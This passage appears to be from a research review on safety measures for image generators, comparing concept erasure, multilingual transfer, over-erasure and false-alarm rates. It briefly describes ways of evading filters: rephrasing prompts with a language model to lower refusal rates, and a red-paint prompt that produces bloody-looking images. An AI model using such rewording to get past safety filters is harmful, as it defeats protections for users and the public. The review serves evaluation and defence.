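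Cartoon characters show the effect of names more clearly. The unprotected model drew Mickey Mouse, whom Italians call Topolino, for 73% of Spanish prompts and 78% of Portuguese ones, but only 34% of Italian ones. It drew Luigi, from Nintendo's games, for 28% of Spanish and Portuguese prompts and 12% of Italian ones, perhaps because Luigi is a common first name in Italy. It drew Buzz Lightyear for 84% to 86% of prompts in all three languages.

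Celebrities provide the best evidence on whether keyword erasure carries over to other languages, because comprehension is less of a problem with them. Erasure mostly does carry over, since six of the seven methods did as well in translation as in English, or slightly better. The exception was AC, where the average rate at which erased celebrities still appeared rose from 2.2% in English to 12.8% in translation. After AC had erased Taylor Swift, translated prompts still produced her 44% of the time. Her English rate can't have been much above 22%, because the average across all ten celebrities was only 2.2%. So a change in the surrounding language can weaken an erasure even when the name probably stayed the same.

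This success is weak evidence that the same would hold for nudity, because a name is the same keyword in every language, while "naked" becomes "nackt" or "desnudo". All five languages also use the Latin alphabet and share a lot of vocabulary with English, so they are an easier test than Chinese, Arabic or Hindi.

### What happens in Chinese

In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared two recent diffusion models with five multimodal language models, which process text and generate images in one system. They wrote 30 detailed unsafe prompts in English, translated them into Chinese, and had bilingual experts check the translations. With external safety filters switched off, they generated ten images per prompt with each model and graded the results using OpenAI's Moderation API.

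| Model | Type | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Diffusion | 0.280 | 0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | Diffusion | 0.200 | 0 |
| Janus Pro | Multimodal language model | 0.613 | 0.197 |

Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored as perfectly safe in Chinese because its images were damaged or had nothing to do with the prompts. Leng and colleagues attribute this apparent safety to the model's limited understanding of the language. Two other multimodal models, Janus and VILA-U, scored 0.183 and 0.243 in Chinese, so models that understand the language do generate unsafe images from Chinese prompts.

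The paper describes the multimodal models' Chinese scores as high, but Janus Pro's is only about a third of its English score. It may understand Chinese prompts less well than English ones, so the confound probably affects multilingual models too, though less severely.

In another experiment, the team took 50 crude prompts from the message board 4chan and made harmless versions by replacing the unsafe words. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced damaged images for 80.0% of the unsafe prompts and 75.5% of the harmless ones, so the unsafe words weren't the main cause. The Moderation API rated 99.4% of the damaged images from unsafe prompts as safe. These prompts were in English, so even in English tests, a model's failure to interpret a prompt can be counted as safety.

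Q16 may make the opposite mistake, so the choice of detector could push a multilingual result in either direction.

A model that avoids unsafe images only because it doesn't understand the prompt can also lose that protection quickly. *SANA 1.5* (2025) reports that fine-tuning the open image generator SANA-1.5 on 100,000 multilingual samples was enough to make it handle prompts that mix English, Chinese and emoji. Similar fine-tuning could raise the unsafe rate of a model that had been declared safe in Chinese, even if nobody changed its safeguards. SANA-1.5's own safeguard is ShieldGemma-2B, a language model that reads the prompt and rejects unsafe requests before generation starts. It has to recognise unsafe requests in every language the generator understands, a requirement that visual definitions are meant to remove.

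### The missing test

A limited search of research papers found no multilingual test of SafeGen, DUO, Co-Erasing or any other visually defined method, and no test of these methods on generators with multilingual text encoders. Such tests may exist in work the search didn't reach, but for now the case for transfer across languages rests on argument rather than measurements.

Only a few suitable generators exist. *When Cultures Meet* (2025) describes AltDiffusion, an open model that replaces CLIP's text encoder with XLM-R, a multilingual language model, and supports 18 languages. Researchers could apply SafeGen's or DUO's training to a model like this and then prompt it in languages not used in that training.

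Researchers would first need to show that the unprotected model understands each language. They could test this with harmless prompts, since a model that can't draw a woman in a red coat when asked in Hindi can't provide useful evidence about nudity in Hindi. They would also need to check the translations and count damaged or unrelated pictures separately from safe ones. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) used a translate-and-verify process to put 1,680 harmful questions for chat models into 12 languages, and a similar process could work for image prompts.

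The visual method would also need to be compared with a strong baseline, the simplest being a keyword-defined method that has the word for the concept in every language tested. Translating a word takes little effort, and the part of *InGuard* that alters prompts already uses a list in both English and Chinese. If a translated list does as well as a set of exemplars, developers who know which languages their users speak have little need for the exemplars. The visual method would have to do better on languages missing from the list, and on slang and indirect descriptions that the list doesn't cover.

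AltDiffusion may be too easy a test. Its developers trained the new encoder partly by teacher learning, in which one network learns to reproduce the outputs of another. This could place translations so close to their English originals that erasing a single English keyword works in all 18 languages. A generator whose encoder learned each language more independently would be a better test of whether the two kinds of definition differ.

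## What visual definitions cost in precision and benign quality

A safeguard that uses a visual definition of nudity can work whatever the prompt's language or phrasing, but it may also react to harmless pictures that look like nudity and so inconvenience ordinary users.

A safeguard can cause three separate problems. It may block or alter a harmless request, such as one for a swimwear advert. It may make the model worse at drawing harmless things that resemble the unsafe concept, which is called over-erasure. It may also lower the quality of everything the model draws, including unrelated subjects such as kitchens and buses. A filter on finished images can only block requests, because it doesn't change the model, while retraining can cause all three problems.

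### Why average scores miss the damage

FID on COCO captions can miss the first two costs because of how it works. An image-recognition network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and FID compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of those numbers for real pictures (r) and generated ones (g):

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

If retraining damages a share s of the generated pictures and shifts their average by d, the overall mean shifts by only sd. If the two means matched beforehand, the first term, the squared distance between them, becomes s²‖d‖². Damaging 1% of the pictures therefore adds one ten-thousandth as much to this term as damaging all of them. The covariance term usually changes little too when s is small.

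COCO has plenty of surfers and beaches but few life drawings or surgical photographs, so damage to those rarer kinds of image will barely affect FID. FID also ignores the captions, so it may not change if a model puts a wetsuit on everyone in a bikini but still produces natural-looking photographs. The CLIP score does take captions into account, but it is also averaged over COCO, so damage to rare kinds of image barely affects it either.

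Li and colleagues, who developed TICoE, erased guns from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then measured how often prompts for similar or related objects still produced those objects.

| Method | FID on COCO | Phones | Cameras | Umbrellas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 98.0% | 92.5% | 96.3% |
| UCE | 35.56 | 93.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| ESD | 31.76 | 79.6% | 68.3% | 92.6% |
| Co-Erasing | 35.94 | 53.1% | 39.7% | 55.6% |
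| TICoE | 30.86 | 95.9% | 92.1% | 96.3% |

Co-Erasing removed more than half of the model's ability to draw cameras and UCE removed very little, yet the two have almost the same FID. The CLIP score doesn't show the loss either, since Co-Erasing and TICoE both scored 0.304.

These results come from TICoE's own tests, and the percentages suggest that each column used only about 50 to 60 prompts. One of the paper's sample "camera" prompts describes a fashion portrait and doesn't mention a camera, so the exact scores may be slightly off. But a few bad prompts can't explain the gap between 39.7% and 87.3%.

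For nudity, the same paper shows pictures of yoga and showering that TICoE preserved, but gives no scores for them. Scores for medical, artistic or swimwear images are rare in this field. These images probably degrade most, but this is inferred from the damage to the concepts "women" and "person" that Bui and colleagues found.

### What the examples teach by accident

The TICoE abstract warns that "naive image-guided methods risk over-erasing unrelated content". According to Li and colleagues, the model can absorb the shape, pose or context of the example images along with the concept itself. Pictures of guns and cameras, for example, often show a hand gripping a dark metal object. Co-Erasing's text-guided refinement should filter out such features, but it apparently missed many of them in this test.

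The results for tench are similar. After Co-Erasing removed tench, prompts for goldfish produced goldfish 48.2% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the original model and 96.3% for TICoE. Keyword erasure also lowered the goldfish rate, to 75.9% with ESD and 59.6% with UCE. Dolphins, which look less like a tench, stayed at 87% or higher with all of these methods.

Park and colleagues similarly caution that unlearning with DUO may affect unrelated concepts that share very similar visual features with the unsafe one. DUO's matched pairs help to protect the background, but they don't help much with swimwear. The two pictures in a pair differ mainly in exposed skin, and nothing in the pair shows how much skin is acceptable, so someone in a bikini can resemble the unsafe picture.

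Park and colleagues suggest adding pairs that include similar concepts, but leave this to future work. For nudity, some of the safe pictures could show people in swimwear instead of full clothing. SafeGen had some success doing this with nude sculptures, but someone has to think of each harmless look-alike in advance. This is much like the problem of listing every unsafe word, which visual definitions were supposed to avoid.

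The people in the example images matter too. Suppose that 90% of a classifier's unsafe examples show women, compared with half of its safe examples. The presence of a woman then counts as evidence of nudity, with a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, while the presence of a man counts against it, with a ratio of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If an ambiguous patch of skin gives odds of 0.2 on its own, a classifier that treats the two clues as independent calculates

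$$0.2\times1.8=0.36 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2\times0.2=0.04$$

For the same patch of skin, these odds correspond to a 26% chance of nudity for the woman and 4% for the man.

The numbers are hypothetical, but any method that generates its own examples runs this risk, because Stable Diffusion's nudes reflect the biases of its training data. Unlike a set of unpaired examples, DUO's pairs should reduce this problem, as long as the editing step adds clothes without changing the person's sex.

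### Blocked requests

The most detailed evidence on blocked requests comes from commercial and open models with safety filters. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write 4,600 harmless prompts that sound risky, then tested five systems on a sample of these and on harmful versions of the same prompts.

FLUX1.1-Pro is the most relevant system because, according to the paper, it relies on a classifier that checks the finished picture. The table lists how often it refused.

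| Category | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 62.0% | 99.5% |
| Violence | 86.5% | 97.0% |
| Self-harm | 35.0% | 92.4% |
| Discrimination | 34.5% | 58.8% |
| Illegal activities | 72.5% | 58.4% |
| Privacy of individuals | 14.5% | 10.0% |

These error rates don't reflect everyday use, because Cheng and colleagues kept only harmless prompts that another model often refused and ran FLUX1.1-Pro at its strictest setting. The system blacks out the pictures it blocks, so nobody could check whether the refusals were correct. Some may have been, because a model can draw nudity for an innocent prompt. Newer systems may behave differently.

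The same paper used a language model to rephrase harmless prompts to avoid refusals, and the result matters for any safeguard that ignores wording. For prompts in the sexual category, the refusal rate of ChatGPT's version of DALL-E 3 fell from 36.5% to 7.0%, but FLUX1.1-Pro's only fell from 62.0% to 41.9%. For illegal activities, DALL-E 3's rate fell from 74.0% to 3.0% and FLUX1.1-Pro's from 72.5% to 46.0%.

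If a classifier responds to the picture, rewording the prompt shouldn't get an attacker past it, but it won't help a harmless user either. The two systems differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean comparison of image and text filters. Rewording can also change a prompt's meaning, which it preserved for only 66% of the sexual-category prompts and 44% of those about illegal activities.

Even a far more accurate detector can flag more harmless requests than unsafe ones, because most requests are harmless. Suppose that 1% of requests are unsafe, and that a detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 requests, 100 are unsafe and the detector catches 95. It also flags 2% of the other 9,900, which is 198. That makes about two harmless requests for every unsafe one it catches. In general, if π is the share of unsafe requests, s the share of these that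 the detector catches and f its false alarm rate, the ratio is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,f}{\pi\,s} = \frac{0.99\times0.02}{0.01\times0.95}\approx 2.1$$

If only 0.1% of requests were unsafe, the detector would flag 21 harmless ones for each unsafe one. If 10% were unsafe, it would flag about one harmless request for every five unsafe ones. A detector's accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe images is therefore a poor guide to what share of its alarms will be correct in practice.

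InGuard's latent detector affected at least 5.5% of harmless requests in its developers' tests. If 1% of traffic were unsafe and the detector caught 95% of it, that rate would mean nearly six false alarms for every correct one. Borderline prompts probably inflated the rate, so the true ratio could be lower.

An average false alarm rate also hides who bears the cost. Suppose 3% of harmless requests involve a lot of bare skin, and the detector flags half of those but only 0.5% of the rest. Its overall rate is

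$$0.03\times0.5+0.97\times0.005\approx0.02$$

The rate is still 2%, but a medical illustrator or a swimwear designer now loses half their pictures, while most other users hardly notice the detector.

### Harms that depend on context

FLUX1.1-Pro refused more harmless prompts about illegal activities than harmful ones. In one example from *OVERT*, systems refused a request for a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes, which counts as harmless, but accepted its harmful counterpart, which describes people in a dimly lit warehouse charting such routes on a map. ChatGPT's DALL-E 3 also refused more harmless prompts than harmful ones in this category, and it probably filters text as well as images, so image classification is probably not the only problem. But an image classifier seems unlikely to do well here, because a meeting around a map looks much the same whatever the people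 are planning.

Cheng and colleagues note that pictures in categories such as privacy and discrimination may look harmless unless the viewer also knows the prompt. For instance, a viewer can't tell from a portrait of a stranger whether that person agreed to it. They therefore showed both the picture and the prompt to the vision-language models that graded the results.

Defining hate visually can also suppress benign images. A swastika can appear in a neo-Nazi poster, in a history textbook and on a Hindu temple. If the exemplars come from posters, the method may also suppress the textbook and the temple. Adding more exemplars helps only when the surroundings make the meaning clear, so it doesn't help with a close-up of the symbol.

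The prompt can supply the missing context, but using it makes the safeguard depend on wording again, and an attacker can claim that a propaganda poster is for a history lesson. This may be one reason visually defined methods have concentrated on nudity, where the picture alone is usually enough to classify it.

Even violence is less clear-cut than nudity. Cheng and colleagues mention a prompt for a baby asleep in a puddle of red paint, a known trick for producing an image that looks bloody. A classifier trained on images of blood might block it, but that would be correct only if the user wanted gore.

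### Keyword-defined methods can be just as imprecise

Over-erasure also occurs in methods that don't use visual definitions. The benchmark by Moon and colleagues also tests precision, though only for methods that don't use exemplars. For each erased concept, they used CLIP to find the 100 most closely related dictionary words, generated ten pictures for each word, and measured how many showed what the word describes. The table gives the averages for nudity, violence and disturbing images on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

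| Method | Unsafe images remaining | Related words still drawn correctly | FID on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.647 | 0.609 | 13.2 |
| UCE | 0.603 | 0.571 | 14.0 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 0.339 | 0.541 | 17.8 |
| AC | 0.438 | 0.453 | 16.4 |
| Receler | 0.272 | 0.327 | 15.9 |
| MACE | 0.344 | 0.133 | 22.2 |
| ESD | 0.343 | 0.124 | 15.7 |
| Selective Amnesia | 0.327 | 0.097 | 53.4 |

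ESD removed about four fifths of the model's ability to generate images for related words, and Selective Amnesia removed slightly more. UCE removed hardly any unsafe images, so it was unlikely to damage much else, which makes its precision score of 0.571 look very high.

The comparison between Safe Latent Diffusion and ESD is more informative because both cut unsafe images by about half. Safe Latent Diffusion kept most of the related words, while ESD lost most of them, so removing that much unsafe content doesn't require losing most of the related words. But ESD has the better FID, so a developer who looked only at FID would choose the method that does far more damage to related content.

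Some of the words closest to "nudity" or "violence" may be unsafe themselves, in which case losing them matters little. The benchmark's Pikachu results don't have this ambiguity. After ESD erased this yellow cartoon character, the model drew a banana for only 2 of 10 banana prompts, down from 8. ESD used a keyword and no example images, so erasing a concept by keyword alone can make a model lose harmless things that share the concept's colour.

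Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, found similar damage to objects that look like the erased one, such as tigers after the removal of cats. They erased ten objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used CLIP to check whether pictures of similar objects were still recognisable. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 65.9% with ESD and to 64.3% with AdvUnlearn. AdvUnlearn defines concepts by keyword and has some of the best scores against adversarial prompts. Some of its robustness may come from suppressing a wide range of related concepts, which is also the main worry about defining concepts with example images.

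UCE kept the figure at 82.7%, but still drew the erased object 41.8% of the time, compared with 8.7% for AdvUnlearn. Amara and colleagues conclude that many of these methods are not ready for real-world use.

Broader wording can reduce precision as much as images do. In TICoE's tests, when every method used the same bank of phrases for guns, UCE's score for cameras fell from 87.3% to 39.7%, the same as Co-Erasing's score with one word. ESD's fell from 68.3% to 60.3%. The phrases also made UCE harder to attack, lowering UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 36% to 20%. Covering more of a concept therefore tends to reduce precision whether the extra coverage comes from words or images, although TICoE's score of 92.1% suggests that careful training can limit the loss.

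### Reported costs by method

Teams' measurements of general quality vary as much as their measurements of safety. SafeGen's developers found almost no change in FID on everyday captions. Meng and colleagues used a different set of COCO captions and found that SafeGen raised FID from 25.22 to 29.96, while ESD lowered it to 24.58. SafeGen had a slightly better CLIP score than ESD (30.61 versus 30.41), so it isn't clear from this test which method harmed general quality more.

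Meng's team also tested Stable Diffusion's filter, which checks finished images. The filter doesn't alter the pictures it lets through, yet the average CLIP score fell from 31.28 to 30.21, below the scores for SafeGen and ESD. The most likely explanation is that the filter wrongly blocked some everyday pictures.

The figures below come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They mainly show that researchers have measured few of the losses in precision and benign quality.

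| Method | Harmless requests blocked or altered | Harmless look-alikes | General quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGen (nudity) | Under 1.4% of harmless images, as judged by volunteers | Can censor sculptures | FID from 20.05 to 20.31, or from 25.22 to 29.96 in Meng's test |
| DUO (nudity) | No figure | Developers warn of possible damage | FID almost the same |
| Co-Erasing (guns) | No figure | Cameras from 92.5% to 39.7% | FID 35.94, with no figure for the original model |
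| TICoE (guns) | No figure | Cameras from 92.5% to 92.1% | FID 30.86, with no figure for the original model |
| InGuard's latent detector | 5.5% to 9.4% of requests | No loss, because the generator stays the same | No loss, for the same reason |

A fair comparison would test each method on the same generator with the same harmless prompts that resemble the unsafe concept, such as breastfeeding, classical sculpture, surgery and beach volleyball. Researchers would adjust each method to remove the same amount of unsafe content, then count blocked or altered pictures separately from badly drawn ones.

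### Computing time, example sets and the people who handle them

Most of these methods need little computing time. In the TICoE team's tests on a single professional graphics card, erasing guns took 52 minutes with TICoE, 121 with Co-Erasing, 44 with ESD and 2 with UCE. Times depend heavily on the set-up. Moon and colleagues, for example, took 106 minutes for ESD on the same type of card. Selective Amnesia is the exception, taking nearly 24 days for each unsafe concept. Methods that act during sampling need little or no training but can slow down the generation of every picture.

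Preparing good examples takes more labor than computing time. For SafePatch, Meng and colleagues generated several candidate images per prompt and ran automatic safety checks on them. A vision-language model then compared each image with its prompt, and people reviewed the ones that passed. The team acknowledges that manual review is subjective, hard to scale and prone to selection bias. SafePatch improved as its training set grew from 1,000 pairs to 10,000, so the hundred or so images that SafeGen needed won't always be enough.

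Unsafe examples also create legal problems. Most countries prohibit possessing sexual images of children, so a developer generally can't build a set of examples for one of the most serious kinds of unsafe content. Many also prohibit computer-generated versions, where developers also can't use the model to generate examples. Storing latents instead of pictures probably doesn't help, because the decoder can turn them back into pictures. A developer may have to suppress nudity in general, using only images of adults as examples. Even then, collecting real pornographic photographs raises questions of consent, copyright and privacy.

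People also have to review the images, and viewing violent or sexual material for long periods can harm them psychologically, as it has harmed some content moderators. Papers on these methods report training time far more often than the hours people spent viewing unsafe images.

SafePatch avoids part of this burden by pairing each unsafe prompt with a safe picture, so it needs no unsafe images for training. Keyword-defined methods don't need them either. But developers still have to test the finished model to know whether a safeguard works, and each failure produces another unsafe image that a person or a program has to classify.
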